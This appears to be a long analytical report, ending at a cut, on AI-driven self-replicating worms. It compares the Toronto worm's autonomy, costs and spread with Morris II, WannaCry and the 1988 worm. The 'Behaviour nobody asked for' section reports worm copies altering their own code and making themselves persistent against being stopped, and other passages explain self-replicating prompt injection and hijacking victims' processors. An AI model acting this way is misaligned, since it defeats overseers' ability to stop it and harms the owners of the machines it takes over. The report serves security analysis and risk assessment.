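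Some groups had only two or three machines, so these averages are weak evidence about Windows or passwords in general. Differences within a group can also be larger than differences between groups. The web group, for example, included both the easiest and the hardest machine in the test.

The harness contributed a lot to the high replication rate. When the model had to install the worm's supporting software by itself, it consistently made errors, especially on machines with very little software installed. The team therefore built tools for packing, transferring and launching the worm. The model then only had to handle unexpected problems, such as a missing permission or a failed installation on an unusual system.

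The 88% also excludes the hardest part of replication, which is setting up a model for the new copy. The laboratory had too few graphics processors to give each simulated network its own, so new copies in all 15 runs used a model running on a shared pool. In a separate test on machines with real graphics processors, where the team supplied administrator logins, the worm launched a copy in 94% of 32 attempts, but it both launched a copy and got a local model working in only 69% of attempts.

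### Why attempts failed

The team classified 442 attempts that failed after the worm had identified the weakness, and attributed 292 of them (66%) to errors in carrying out a suitable attack. In 165 of these cases, the model made a syntax error in a command, such as a misplaced quotation mark. In another 71, it used a tool with the wrong settings, and in 52 it completed some steps of an attack but could not connect them.

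In 109 cases, or 25%, the model knew what kind of weakness to look for but could not find the part of the system that contained it. Only 18 failures occurred because the model listed the right weakness but pursued the wrong one. Guan and colleagues infer that the model was limited less by its strategic reasoning than by its precision, and they expect the success rate to rise as small models get better at writing code.

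The inference is reasonable, but it leaves out the attempts that failed earlier. In 169 attempts, the worm never identified the weakness because its investigation or reasoning failed. Most often, the model gathered enough information but drew the wrong conclusion. In 76 cases, it recognised that a website was the way in but proposed common web flaws that the site did not have. When these earlier failures are included, faulty attack code explains a little under half of all failures to gain privileged access.

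### Flaws disclosed after the model's training

A model has no built-in knowledge of flaws disclosed after its training data ends. To test whether this protects machines with recent flaws, the researchers gave three of the 33 machines flaws disclosed in April and May 2026. One machine had a flaw in Marimo, a program for writing and running Python code, and the other two had flaws in the core of Linux. The researchers added public material about these flaws to the collection that the harness searches.

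The worm gained privileged access in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines, or 61%. It succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts on the Marimo machine, 15 of 17 on one Linux machine and 13 of 23 on the other. For each Linux flaw, a single document was enough, and the team did not have to retrain the model or change the harness.

The worm broke into these machines more often than into the network as a whole, where about a third of attempts succeeded. On a machine with a similar Linux flaw from 2022, which was public long before the model's training, only 10 of 36 attempts succeeded. One machine doesn't prove much, but the result fits the team's view that a small model can do better with the right document than with its own knowledge alone. It also helped that the exploit for one of the new Linux flaws worked almost every time, as security researchers had already found.

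The researchers put the documents into the collection beforehand, so the worm did not have to find them. Fortune reported that the worm could read new advisories online in real time, but the test machines had no direct internet access. The documents for the Linux flaws also included public instructions for exploiting those flaws, which a typical warning notice does not. The experiment therefore shows that the worm can use such instructions once it has them, but it did not test whether the worm could find them or work out an attack from a description of a flaw alone.

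Outside the laboratory, the worm may be able to find the documents easily. According to U of T Engineering News, it could gain internet access in an uncontrolled setting and look for notices about new flaws. Guan and colleagues say it could take in information about a newly published flaw within hours, before most organisations had installed a patch. They did not measure this, but human attackers already work at that speed, and were exploiting the Marimo flaw within 10 hours of its disclosure.

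All the weaknesses in the test were publicly known or of a familiar kind. The worm did not discover any zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, and the researchers who built it did not design it to. They point out that most real attacks use known flaws and careless settings, so a worm can do a lot of damage without finding anything new.

### What the authors withheld

The public account explains what the harness's main components are for but omits much of how they work. It describes only five of the specialised model runs. It also leaves out details of most of the replication tools, and of how the worm generates and refines hypotheses, assesses a captured machine's hardware and recovers a lost session. The team wanted to give other scientists enough information to judge the threat without giving attackers instructions.

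The model's name is also missing, and Scientific American confirms only that it is freely available. Open-weight models that fit on one processor vary considerably in ability, so outsiders can't tell whether the team chose one of the best of 2025 or an average one. If an average model was enough, many others would probably work too, and the threat would be broader than if only the best had worked.

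The omissions make the worm harder, but not impossible, for others to recreate. According to U of T Engineering News, building such a worm still requires technical expertise. Anyone can download the model, so most of that expertise would have to go into the harness.

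## How much each worm decides for itself

According to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, the Toronto worm spread across its test network "with no human intervention". So did the first internet worm in 1988, which used no AI at all. To find what is new about the Toronto worm, it helps to divide autonomy into six questions:

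| | 1988 worm | WannaCry | Morris II | Toronto worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need an operator after release? | No | No | No | No |
| What triggers the next step? | The program itself, once it is running | The program itself, once it is running | A new email or a request for a draft; in the image version, the infected email's arrival | The program itself, once it is running |
| Who picks the target? | The program, from information it collects | The program, by scanning for machines | Whoever writes to the user, or the user; in the image version, the assistant's model | The worm, from the machines it can reach |
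| Who picks the method? | The author, who wrote a short list | The author, who built in one main exploit | The author, who wrote one text | The model, for each machine |
| Can it recover from a failure? | It tries the next method on its list | It moves on to other machines | The same text may work on a later email | It revises its plan, or another copy tries again |
| Does it supply its own computing? | Yes, the victims' machines run it | Yes, the victims' machines run it | No, it relies on the assistant's model | Yes by design, but not in the main tests |

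### No operator after release

According to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), the 1988 attack began on the evening of 2 November, when someone ran a program on one or more machines. The program collected information about hosts, networks and users, and used it to reach other machines. *With Microscope and Tweezers*, another analysis of the attack, calls the program a virus but describes the same cycle, in which each infected computer tried to break into others.

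WannaCry needed no more supervision than that. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) explains that the US National Security Agency developed the exploit WannaCry used, which works without the victim clicking on anything. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017, and WannaCry's creators used it within two months. Once released, the worm spread by itself until its accidental off switch halted it seven hours later.

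People who use AI in attacks have usually stayed more involved. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which the company's coding agent carried out 80–90% of the operations and people stepped in at four to six decision points. In another case, mentioned by The Hacker News (2026), an attacker broke into a server running Marimo and then used an AI agent for the later stages. Running without an operator is therefore an advance for attacks directed by a language model, although ordinary worms have done it for decades.

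### What Morris II leaves to other people

Morris II has no operator, but it depends on people who unknowingly help it. In the database version, the email or drafting request that triggers the next copy also determines who receives it, so the worm controls neither when nor where it spreads.

The image version of Morris II spreads as soon as it arrives, and the assistant's model picks the recipients during the attack. The model picks them as it would for any email it had decided to forward, and doesn't search for contacts whose assistants the worm could infect.

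The attacker also fixes the method in advance, in the text of the self-replicating prompt. The prompt specifies what to steal but leaves the presentation to the model. Only the harmful part of the output varies. Cohen and colleagues call this variation "morphing" and attribute it to randomness in how a model chooses words. They kept this randomness low in the March 2024 test, so much of the variation there probably came from differences in the emails the model processed.

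Morphing may make the stolen data look different in each email, but it doesn't help the worm spread. If a model ignores the prompt, the infected email stays in the database and may succeed when a later search retrieves it, but its text will be exactly the same. Morris II can't detect that the prompt failed or write a better one, so if an email provider blocks that text, the attacker has to write a new version.

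### Whose computers run the model

The 1988 worm and WannaCry were ordinary programs, and any machine they could infect could also run them. A worm that uses a language model needs much more computing power, so it may depend on someone who can cut it off. In the Morris II tests with Gemini and GPT-4, the model ran on Google's or OpenAI's servers, and either company could have refused the request or changed the model.

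Guan and colleagues designed the Toronto worm to carry its own model so that it would not depend on a commercial AI company. A worm with administrator rights could instead look for its victims' passwords to commercial AI services and use those. The team left this out to show that the worm could work without any AI company.

In the 15 main runs, however, the worm's copies used the laboratory's shared pool of processors outside the test network instead of supplying their own computing. Each new copy sent its requests to the copy that had created it, which passed them back along the chain to the first machine, the only one that contacted the pool. Guan and colleagues write that the worm has no single point of failure, because copies can switch to another captured machine when one goes down. That describes the design, but in the main runs, switching off the first machine would have cut every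 copy off from its model.

The separate test with real graphics processors shows that the missing step is possible, but no published run combines that step with a week of unsupervised spreading.

### Encoded and generated logic

The largest difference between the Toronto worm and the other three is in who picks the method. Guan and colleagues describe it as a difference between *encoded logic*, which the author writes before release, and *generated logic*, which the model produces during the attack. They use this distinction to argue that patching will not stop the new kind of worm. Their argument runs as follows:

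1. Older worms carry encoded logic. Their attacks fail on machines that differ from what the author expected.
2. Encoded logic covers a fixed set of flaws, so patching those flaws stops the worm.
3. The Toronto worm generates its logic. It examines a machine, works out an attack and revises the attack if it fails.
4. Its possible attacks therefore do not form a fixed set that defenders can patch.
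5. So closing one flaw blocks one route but does not stop the worm.

The first premise holds even for worms with several methods. *The internet worm*, a study of the 1988 attack, reports that the program's decompiled code contained "a battery of attacks". The program could also make simple choices, such as where to go next, but its author had foreseen each one. A machine safe from every attack in the battery was safe from the worm.

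The second premise is true only once people have installed the patches, and many had not when WannaCry struck. The Hacker News argues that the Toronto worm and WannaCry have this delay in common, not the scale of the damage. An organisation that leaves a serious flaw unpatched for months is exposed to both kinds of worm. Generated logic matters more to an organisation that patches quickly but still has reused passwords or badly set permissions, because a worm like WannaCry would have nothing to exploit there.

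The best evidence for the third premise is that the worm did about as well against general weaknesses as against catalogued flaws with published attack code. Guan and colleagues also reconstruct one complete attack from the worm's records. At each stage the model identified several possible weaknesses, tested some of them, and dropped those that the machine's responses ruled out. That process is hard to describe as a script, though one reconstruction can't show how typical it was.

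Generating an attack on the spot also has drawbacks. WannaCry used an NSA exploit that was already finished, whereas the Toronto worm's model often wrote commands that didn't work. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, told The New York Times that AI systems tend to be "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour can set off security defences. The test network had no such defences, so the worm's mistakes only slowed it down.

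The fourth premise needs a limit. The worm's creators didn't list its possible attacks in advance, but TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* points out that the worm can find only known weaknesses. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, similarly told Live Science that the intelligence lies in how quickly the worm can choose and order attacks on weaknesses that people have already identified. A machine with none of these weaknesses would have been safe from the prototype.

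Few real machines are in that condition. In the article that The Star reprinted, Papernot says that "you have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this", and adds that this is not currently feasible. "Perfectly secure" overstates what is needed against the prototype, since a machine could resist it and still contain undiscovered flaws. But closing every known weakness on every machine is far more work than installing the one patch that blocked WannaCry.

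The experiment supports the conclusion well for a whole network, but less well for a single machine. The 33 machines had many different weaknesses, so patching one weakness would have left most of the network open. This reading fits Papernot's statement that there is no longer "a single software fix" that protects devices from the worm.

Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, went further in Live Science: "Patch one hole, and it finds another." If he means another hole in the same machine, nobody has tested the claim. Guan and colleagues report no run in which they repaired a machine's planted weakness to see whether the worm found another way in. Their inventory of the network lists one planned route for each machine. On most machines that route had two steps, so blocking either one might have kept the worm from gaining full control. Real machines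 may well have more than one hole, but the experiment doesn't show how good the worm is at finding a second one.

### How much the harness decides

The Toronto worm's harness fixes the order of the phases, limits the tools and steps in each, selects the written guidance that the model sees, and handles most of the installation of a new copy. A sceptic could therefore argue that this worm also has encoded logic, which has been moved into the harness.

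The objection is strongest for recovery from failure. One run of the model assesses whether the attack is making progress, but a counter in the software forces a change of approach after several negative assessments. Guan and colleagues say they built the harness this way to avoid relying on the model to detect a lack of progress. The worm as a whole recovers from failure, but the people who set the counter partly decide when it gives up on an approach.

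Software filters the list of possible targets and keeps two copies of the worm from attacking the same machine. The public version of the paper leaves out how the filter works, so readers also can't tell how much of the choice is left to the model.

Guan and colleagues base their reply on a distinction between information, which includes what a model learned in training and what it finds in its input, and decision-making, which is what the model does with that information. They argue that small models already decide well enough to be dangerous and mainly lack facts, which the harness supplies. They also suggest that a supplied fact can prompt the model to use related knowledge it already had, so one hint may be enough for it to complete the rest of an attack.

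The researchers argue that operating systems differ too much for any replication tool to install the worm everywhere, so the model still has to deal with whatever goes wrong. They think the tools shift the model's work from writing routine commands to solving problems.

The reply works for the library of guidance and the collection of documents about known flaws. It works less well for the phases, the step limits and the forced changes of approach, because these determine what the model does next and when it stops, rather than giving it facts about its target. The authors set these rules before the worm ran. If autonomy is the share of choices the worm makes during the attack, the rules reduce it.

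The Toronto worm still decides more for itself than the older worms did. The code of the 1988 worm contained the actual attacks. The Toronto harness encodes a procedure and can tell the model to look for a way in or test a different suspicion, but the model generates most of what happens within that procedure. The harness contains no attack for a badly built company website, so the model has to work out what is wrong with the site and write the commands.

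How much the harness supplies and how much the model works out for itself depends on the target, so a single figure for the harness's share would hide the variation. For the new Linux flaws, the harness supplied a document with public instructions for exploiting them, which the model had to adapt to the target machine. When a weakness had no published attack, the model had only general techniques to build on.

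No published run separates the model's contribution from the harness's. All 15 main runs used the same model in the same harness. The comparison with and without Metasploit tests an outside toolkit, not the harness, and seems to use different groups of machines rather than the same machines both ways. In the test with real graphics processors, the team gave the worm administrator logins, so that test measured only installation.

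Three further experiments would help settle the dispute. The first would run the same model in a much simpler harness, and the second would run a weaker or stronger model in the existing one. The third, and most informative, would keep the harness and its tools but replace the model's choices with a fixed script. If the script took over nearly as many machines as the model did, the worm would be closer to a well-equipped version of the older kind than its authors believe. If the script failed on most of the machines whose weaknesses have no standard form, their account would be much better supported.

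The existing results offer some indirect evidence that the model's choices matter. The harness stayed the same, yet attempts on the same machine often ended differently, as on the machine where 10 of 33 succeeded. Some of this variation must come from circumstances, such as which passwords other copies had already found, but the rest probably comes from the model choosing differently each time. The worm's errors are also indirect evidence of this. When it identified a weakness but failed to exploit it, the most common cause was malformed attack code, which a tested script would rarely contain.

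The team also describes a problem that the harness's instructions to the model did not cover. On one machine, a mistake in the laboratory's own setup stopped the worm from downloading software it needed. The model worked out the cause and obtained the software another way. This is only one episode, but it is better evidence of independent problem-solving than a success on a machine for which the harness had relevant guidance.

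### Behaviour nobody asked for

Copies of the worm sometimes changed their own code, and in two runs they made themselves persistent, so they would restart if stopped. Nobody had told them to do either. Guan and colleagues present these cases as anecdotes and don't report how often such things happened. They think the model inferred the value of persistence from its general objective of keeping a copy running.

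If that is right, the model can reach a goal in ways its designers did not list, including by altering the program it belongs to, so any safety check inside such a worm is unreliable. WannaCry's accidental off switch worked because every copy ran the check as written. The Toronto team could not count on its worm to do the same, so it enforced the worm's isolation from outside the infected machines.

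The episodes are much weaker evidence about intent. Guan and colleagues write that nothing in the harness encouraged this behaviour. That is true of the particular actions, but the harness told the model to get a new copy running, and all the actions they describe served the worm's assigned task of spreading. A model with its own wish to survive would have acted the same way as one just pursuing its task, so these cases can't distinguish between the two. A better test would make the task conflict with survival, for example by instructing a copy to shut itself down and checking whether it did. Guan and colleagues report no such test.

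## What the spread costs and who pays

The Toronto worm needs far more computing power than earlier worms because its model must work out an attack on each machine. Guan and colleagues argue that the victims' own processors supply this power, so the attacker pays nothing for each new infection. Building and releasing the worm still cost something, and those costs fall on different people.

### Building, releasing and spreading

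| | WannaCry | Morris II | Toronto worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the worm | An exploit that the NSA had developed, plus the code around it | A prompt, which can include a publicly shared jailbreak | A free model, plus a harness built by specialists |
| Releasing it | One machine that can reach others | One email | One infected machine in the network, and access to a large processor |
| One more infection | Almost nothing, because the victim's machine runs the program | Almost nothing, because the victim's email service runs the model | Hundreds of runs of the model, on victims' processors if the worm has captured any |

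WannaCry's creators did not have to do the hardest part of building the worm, because the NSA had already done it. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to a worm of that kind is developing an "elite exploit", which spreads without any user action, gives the attacker high privileges and works on widely used software. The experts and forecasters they surveyed broadly agreed that this is much harder than the other tasks, in many cases by a factor of ten or more.

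The Toronto worm uses publicly known weaknesses, so its builders didn't need to develop an elite exploit. They used a free model and did not train it further. Their main expense was skilled labour, since five of the six authors worked on parts of the harness. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security tester who doubted that the results would carry over to real companies, told Goldman (2026) in *A new AI-powered computer worm* that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to build autonomous attacks, but the Toronto project is weak evidence for this because experts built it.

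However, a harness is software, so a second attacker could copy it for free if it leaked, as the NSA's exploit did. Halstead and Righetti suggest that individual hackers might then use it. Between 1998 and 2005, such hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Halstead and Righetti expect that many people would take advantage if AI made such attacks easier again.

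An attacker can release Morris II with one email, but the Toronto worm needs an infected machine inside the target network and a processor that can run its model. Guan and colleagues assume this first processor belongs to a machine the worm captured earlier, outside the network. An attacker with no captured machines would have to buy, rent or steal one.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the third cost, for one more infection, was already close to zero for ordinary worms. They claim to have made it cheap to tailor an attack to each machine. An attacker who wanted that used to pay specialists to work on every new target, but in the Toronto design the specialists do their work once, before release.

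### Whose processors do the work

Morris II also relies on a language model for every infection, and the attacker doesn't pay for that either. When Maria's assistant answers Tom's email, the company that provides the assistant runs the model, and Maria or her employer may pay for it through a subscription. The assistant would have run the model for Tom's email anyway, so the worm adds only the processing of its own text and a longer reply. Failed attempts are also free for the attacker, so a success rate of one in five doesn't make Morris II expensive to spread.

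The Toronto worm creates computing work that no user requested. Guan and colleagues say that it runs its model hundreds of times per target to examine the machine, plan an attack and write commands. In their design, the infected machines with suitable processors share this work and do it for all the other infected machines.

Under this arrangement, an infected camera gives the worm another position from which to attack but does none of its reasoning. Tom Vazdar's remark to Live Science that "a camera becomes a thinking node in the attack network" is therefore misleading. The camera also adds to the load on the captured processors, so the worm needs more large machines as it infects more small devices.

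The victims therefore pay for the electricity, and their own work on the machines slows down. A later worm could also use stolen logins to rent cloud processors in a victim's name, and the victim would be billed directly.

### Can captured machines supply enough computing?

The marginal cost is zero only if the network contains suitable processors and the worm captures those machines and runs its model on them. Together, the captured machines must also have enough capacity for all the other copies. Guan and colleagues tested some of these conditions, but not all of them in one experiment.

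The 15 main runs took place at the same time and used the laboratory's shared pool of 30 processors. Twenty were RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards, each able to handle about six requests at once, and ten were A100 data-centre processors, each able to handle about three. Together they could handle about 150 requests at once, or about ten per run.

The worm had capacity for ten simultaneous requests from the first hour, which Guan and colleagues compare to a worm that has already captured a few machines with graphics processors. By their figures, that capacity would take about two of the workstation cards or three to four A100s. A worm starting with a single graphics processor would have had to work more slowly until it captured others, and the team accepts that the spread in its main runs may have been faster than such an attacker could achieve.

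The separate test with real processors and ready-made administrator logins used the five machines that stood in for computers with large processors. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), the worm got its model running on the machine and launched a new copy that used it. It launched a new copy in 93.8% of attempts overall, because the copy could still use the shared pool when the model failed to start.

Most of the difference came from ordinary software problems, such as missing components and a model service that failed to start. Guan and colleagues expect better packaging to fix many of these. With only 32 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%, but even 50% would be enough for a worm that can try again on the next suitable machine.

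The combined rate for breaking in and installing the model would be lower. On the Marimo machine, for example, which was one of the five, the worm gained administrator rights in 13 of 27 attempts in the main runs. If installation then succeeded 68.8% of the time, about one attempt in three would have produced a working model.

The weakest evidence concerns how common suitable processors are. The team gave 5 of its 33 machines (15%) the role of running the worm's model, and a real company might have a much smaller share of such machines or none. To show that suitable processors are widespread, Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors over four years, most with enough memory for the model. Nvidia does not publish the number, so they divided its data-centre revenue by typical prices.

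That estimate looks high because it starts from about $472 billion in revenue, while Nvidia's reported figures for those four financial years add up to roughly $371 billion. At the team's cited prices of $25,000 to $40,000 each, $371 billion would buy about 9 to 15 million processors.

Guan and colleagues say that cloud providers, research clusters and companies all use these processors, but they do not break down the total by group, so even an exact total would not show who owns the processors. A million processors in a few well-guarded data centres would help the worm much less than the same number spread across ordinary offices. The team lists the density of suitable machines as a question for future work.

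The zero-cost claim therefore describes the design reasonably well in a network with several vulnerable machines of the right kind. In a network with none, the worm would have to keep using processors elsewhere, and the attacker would have to pay for them unless they were stolen too.

### What the computing would cost at market prices

The size of the shared pool allows a rough estimate of what the attacker would owe if nobody else paid. The calculation is this report's own estimate, not a figure from the Toronto team. Thirty processors shared among 15 runs is two per run, and each run lasted 168 hours and infected 20.4 machines on average:

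2 processors × 168 hours ÷ 20.4 infected machines ≈ 16.5 processor-hours per infected machine

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median rental price of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for a group of processors that includes the A100. At that rate, each infected machine would cost about $26. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $2.82 an hour for the faster H100, which would raise the figure to about $46. Neither price exactly fits the pool, which consisted mostly of workstation cards. The estimate also assumes that all the processors worked throughout the week, so it is too high if they were sometimes idle.

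The $26 average includes the cost of failed attempts. The worm made about 64 attempts per run, so each attempt used around 5.3 processor-hours, worth about $8. It captured the easiest machine on every attempt, at a cost of about $8. It captured the hardest once in 54 attempts, which comes to roughly $450 if those attempts were of average length. Each additional machine on a network therefore costs more to infect as the worm runs out of easy ones, even if someone else pays.

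These sums are small compared with what a specialist would charge to break into a machine by hand. An attacker targeting one company could rent two processors for the week for about $540, so the Toronto worm would be cheap even without stolen computing power. The bigger advantage of stealing it is that no supplier can close the attacker's account.

If each infection took the same amount of processor time, a worm that infected 200,000 machines in a week would need about 3.3 million processor-hours, worth more than $5 million. That would take nearly 20,000 processors running day and night. Few attackers could pay for that or hide it, so a worm on that scale would have to run on captured machines.

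How quickly the worm's computing power could grow depends heavily on how many of the machines it infects have a suitable processor. In the main runs, each processor supported about ten infections a week. If 15% of newly infected machines have a suitable processor, as in the test network, and the model installs successfully 68.8% of the time, each working processor would add about one more per week, and the worm's computing power would double weekly. If only 1% had one, doubling would take about ten weeks. This calculation ignores repeated installation attempts and any machines that defenders recover, but it shows why the missing figure on ownership matters so much.

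### What the press meant by "cheap"

News reports called the worm cheap without distinguishing between these costs. Gizmodo's *‘A Fundamentally New Threat’* reported that the worm could take over a network "at almost no cost". This is close to the team's claim about marginal cost, but readers could easily take it to mean that the whole operation costs almost nothing. Live Science called the worm cheap in its headline and quoted Vazdar's view that the attacker's marginal cost "drops to essentially zero".

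Scientific American emphasised that anyone can download the model. That removes one cost of building the worm, but not the cost of the harness or the hardware. The model in this experiment needed a processor with 80 GB of memory, so Live Science was wrong to write that it can run "on normal computers".

The computing for the research was fairly inexpensive. Renting all 30 processors for the week of the main runs, at $1.60 an hour each, would have cost about $8,000. That excludes development, earlier trials and the researchers' salaries, which probably cost much more.

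### Whether capable models now need less memory

If a smaller model could do the same work, many more machines could run it, and the shortage of large processors would matter less. A model needs memory roughly equal to its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 GB at 16 bits per parameter but only 15 GB at 4 bits, plus some working memory. The 4-bit version would fit on a high-end gaming graphics card.

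In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of replication, but made mistakes when they had to carry out the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models managed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

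The same project split a model across cheap devices. *Anthropic惊人预警*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, says the researchers connected 15 Android TV boxes with 4 GB of memory each. Each box ran a few layers of a 26-billion-parameter model and passed its results to the next. The boxes had 60 GB in total, so the split mainly avoided the need for a single machine with that much memory.

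This arrangement is slow. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of text, per second. If attacking one machine took 300 runs of the model and each produced 500 tokens, generating the output alone would take about four and a half days. The boxes shared a local network, and hijacked boxes in different homes would probably be even slower.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) likewise reports that such a worm would take days to copy itself. The researchers based their estimate on Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices. They called the estimate rough because it relied on one type of gadget and one past case.

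Running a model on a small device is also easier than using it to break into other machines. According to the security news site CSO, earlier research found that open-weight models compressed to fit on one processor performed poorly at finding and exploiting flaws. But Daniel dos Santos, of the security company Forescout, told CSO that many available models are good enough with the right harness. The Toronto results support his claim for a model that needs 80 GB. Zhou and Freeman's results suggest that much smaller models are close to being able to replicate, but don't show that one could match the Toronto worm's success against 33 machines with different vulnerabilities.

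## Which machines each worm can infect, how far and how fast

Infection counts for the two worms are not directly comparable, because Morris II infects mailboxes and the Toronto worm takes over whole computers or devices. Morris II adds one email to a mailbox, and that email can affect only what the assistant does with the owner's mail. The Toronto worm gains administrator control, which lets it read files, change settings and install programs. A mailbox usually sits on an email provider's servers, so wiping the owner's laptop would not usually remove Morris II.

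The two teams also defined infection differently. The Morris II team counted a mailbox as infected once its assistant had saved the attacker's email, even if no search ever found it. The Toronto team counted a replication only when a new copy was running on the captured machine.

A worm's reach has four parts: the kinds of host it can infect, the share of them it infects, the number of generations it lasts, and its speed. Neither team measured all four. Cohen and colleagues measured how often Morris II succeeded per email and along a chain of copies, but they did not release it among working assistants and count the infected mailboxes. Guan and colleagues released their worm and counted the machines it infected, but only on one network design with 33 machines.

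### Kinds of host

Cohen and colleagues list four conditions that make an application a possible host for the database version of Morris II:

1. It accepts input from users, so an attacker can get a message into it.
2. It keeps adding new data to its database.
3. It can communicate with other people's copies of the same application.
4. It uses retrieval-augmented generation to write the messages that pass between them.

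The worm needs the first two conditions to enter an application and the last two to spread from it. A customer-service chatbot that looks up answers in a fixed set of manuals fails the second condition. A private note-taking assistant that never sends anything fails the third. Cohen and colleagues judge that the email assistants in Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini for Workspace, and some personal assistants such as Siri, meet all four. They did not test the worm on Siri.

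The Toronto worm needs a machine that it can contact over the network, that has a weakness it can exploit, and that can run its program. The paper does not compare the worm's success on Linux machines, Windows machines and smart devices, but its results for individual machines make the comparison possible. Copies skip machines that the worm already holds, so each success on a machine should come from a different run. The table shows how often the worm gained privileged access at some point during the week:

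| Kind of host | Machines | Captured, out of all chances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart and industrial devices | 4 | 50 of 60 | 83% |
| Linux servers and workstations | 25 | 256 of 365 | 70% |
| Windows machines | 4 | 31 of 60 | 52% |

Each machine in each run counts as one chance. The Linux row leaves out the ten runs in which a setup error made one machine impossible to exploit.

The worm probably compromised the devices most often because they were simple targets. On three of the four, it gained administrator rights as soon as it got in. All four were virtual machines running the same small version of Linux, so they were less varied than the labels "printer" and "camera" suggest. Real devices run their manufacturers' own software, often on other kinds of processor, and some have too little memory or storage for the worm's program even without the model.

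The University of Toronto experiment covered two families of operating system. It included no Macs or phones, and the closest it came to a power grid was one simulated industrial sensor. The university's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* says "Every online device is a potential target" and extends the risk from laptops to the power grid. That claim is defensible for the method, since nothing in the design ties the worm to one product.

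Household gadgets entered the discussion mostly in October, when Anthropic warned about AI worms. eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) presents that warning as the latest in a series of studies on self-spreading malware. Vennavally-Rao mentions robot vacuums and smart fridges as possible hosts, but Guan and colleagues did not test their worm on either device.

### From one infected mailbox to the next

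In the Enron test, about 20% of the replies and expanded drafts carried Morris II onward when the assistant passed 20 stored emails to the model. A short calculation shows what this could mean for one infected mailbox. Suppose its assistant writes ten emails, every recipient has a susceptible assistant, and each email has an independent 20% chance of infecting its recipient. The chance of at least one new infection is

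1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89%

and the average number of new infections is two. Now suppose only one recipient in ten has a susceptible assistant. The chance per email falls to 2%, and the chance of at least one new infection from ten emails becomes

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

with an average of 0.2 new infections. The mailbox would have to send about 110 emails, not ten, to bring the chance back up to 89%.

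A shortage of susceptible recipients slows Morris II more than it stops it, because the infected message stays in the database and has another chance to spread with every email. But the 20% should fall as the mailbox fills up, which limits this effect.

Both calculations probably overstate the worm's spread. Emails on the same subject tend to retrieve the same stored messages, so successes would cluster. Ten emails would still produce two infected ones on average, but more batches of ten would produce none. People also write repeatedly to the same few colleagues, and ten emails to three people can infect three mailboxes at most.

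Susceptible recipients are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because an employer that buys an email assistant usually buys it for many of its staff. The first calculation may therefore be more accurate for mail within such a company, and the second for its mail to outsiders. Morris II could then infect much of one organisation but only occasionally spread beyond it.

### Twenty copies in a row

A worm that spreads by having a model rewrite it could stop spreading if the model copies one instruction badly. Cohen and colleagues tested this by putting their 20 Enron employees in 50 random orders and passing the worm from one employee to the next in each, with Gemini 1.5 Flash writing the email at every hop.

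The rate of copying the prompt and leaking data stayed above 90% until about the 11th hop. By the 20th hop, it had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the model received at once.

The test supplied the infected message every time, so it left out retrieval, the step where Morris II fails most often. At a rate of one new infection per five emails, a chain of 20 hops would take about 100 emails, even if every recipient were susceptible.

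Cohen and colleagues attribute the late decline to randomness in a model's output, but that explanation seems incomplete. If each hop carried the same small risk of failure, the losses would start at once, and a chain that reached 40% at the 20th hop would already be down to about 60% at the 11th. Later copies were apparently harder to produce. One possible cause is leftover text building up in the email as it moves along, but the researchers did not test this.

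The result also depended on the model. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced the worm almost every time through all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate had fallen to 64% by the last hop. The attacker does not need to know which model a victim's assistant uses, and the same prompt worked, to different degrees, on models from more than one company. Each of these chains used a single model, but in real correspondence the worm would often pass from one company's model to another's. The model that reproduced it least reliably might then limit how far it spread.

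The Toronto worm is less prone to copying errors because ordinary software transfers its files. A seventh-generation copy is the same program as the first unless a copy along the way has edited its own code.

### One week in the test network

Guan and colleagues report these averages for their 15 runs of seven days each. The ± figures reflect differences between runs.

| Result by the end of the week | Machines per run | Share of the 33 machines | Share of the row above |
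|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness correctly identified | 31.3 ± 1.7 | 95% | – |
| Privileged access gained | 23.1 ± 3.9 | 70% | 74% |
| New copy running | 20.4 ± 3.2 | 62% | 88% |

A machine counts towards these shares if any attempt on it succeeded during the week, so they are much higher than the success rates for single attempts, only about a third of which produced a new copy. The worm eventually identified the weakness on nearly every machine, so most of the machines it had not captured by the end were ones whose weakness it had identified but could not exploit.

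The worm reached an average of 5.1 generations and a maximum of seven, which it reached in two runs. In the run that Guan and colleagues present as representative, it spread to 27 machines over five generations.

These seven generations and Morris II's 20 hops measure different things. Cohen and colleagues arranged their chain in a straight line and fixed its length in advance. In the Toronto network, every machine could contact every other, so the first copy could in principle have infected all the rest in a single generation. A higher number of generations would not have meant a wider spread. The generations show that a copy several steps from the original could still find a machine, break into it and install another copy.

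### The 73.8% figure

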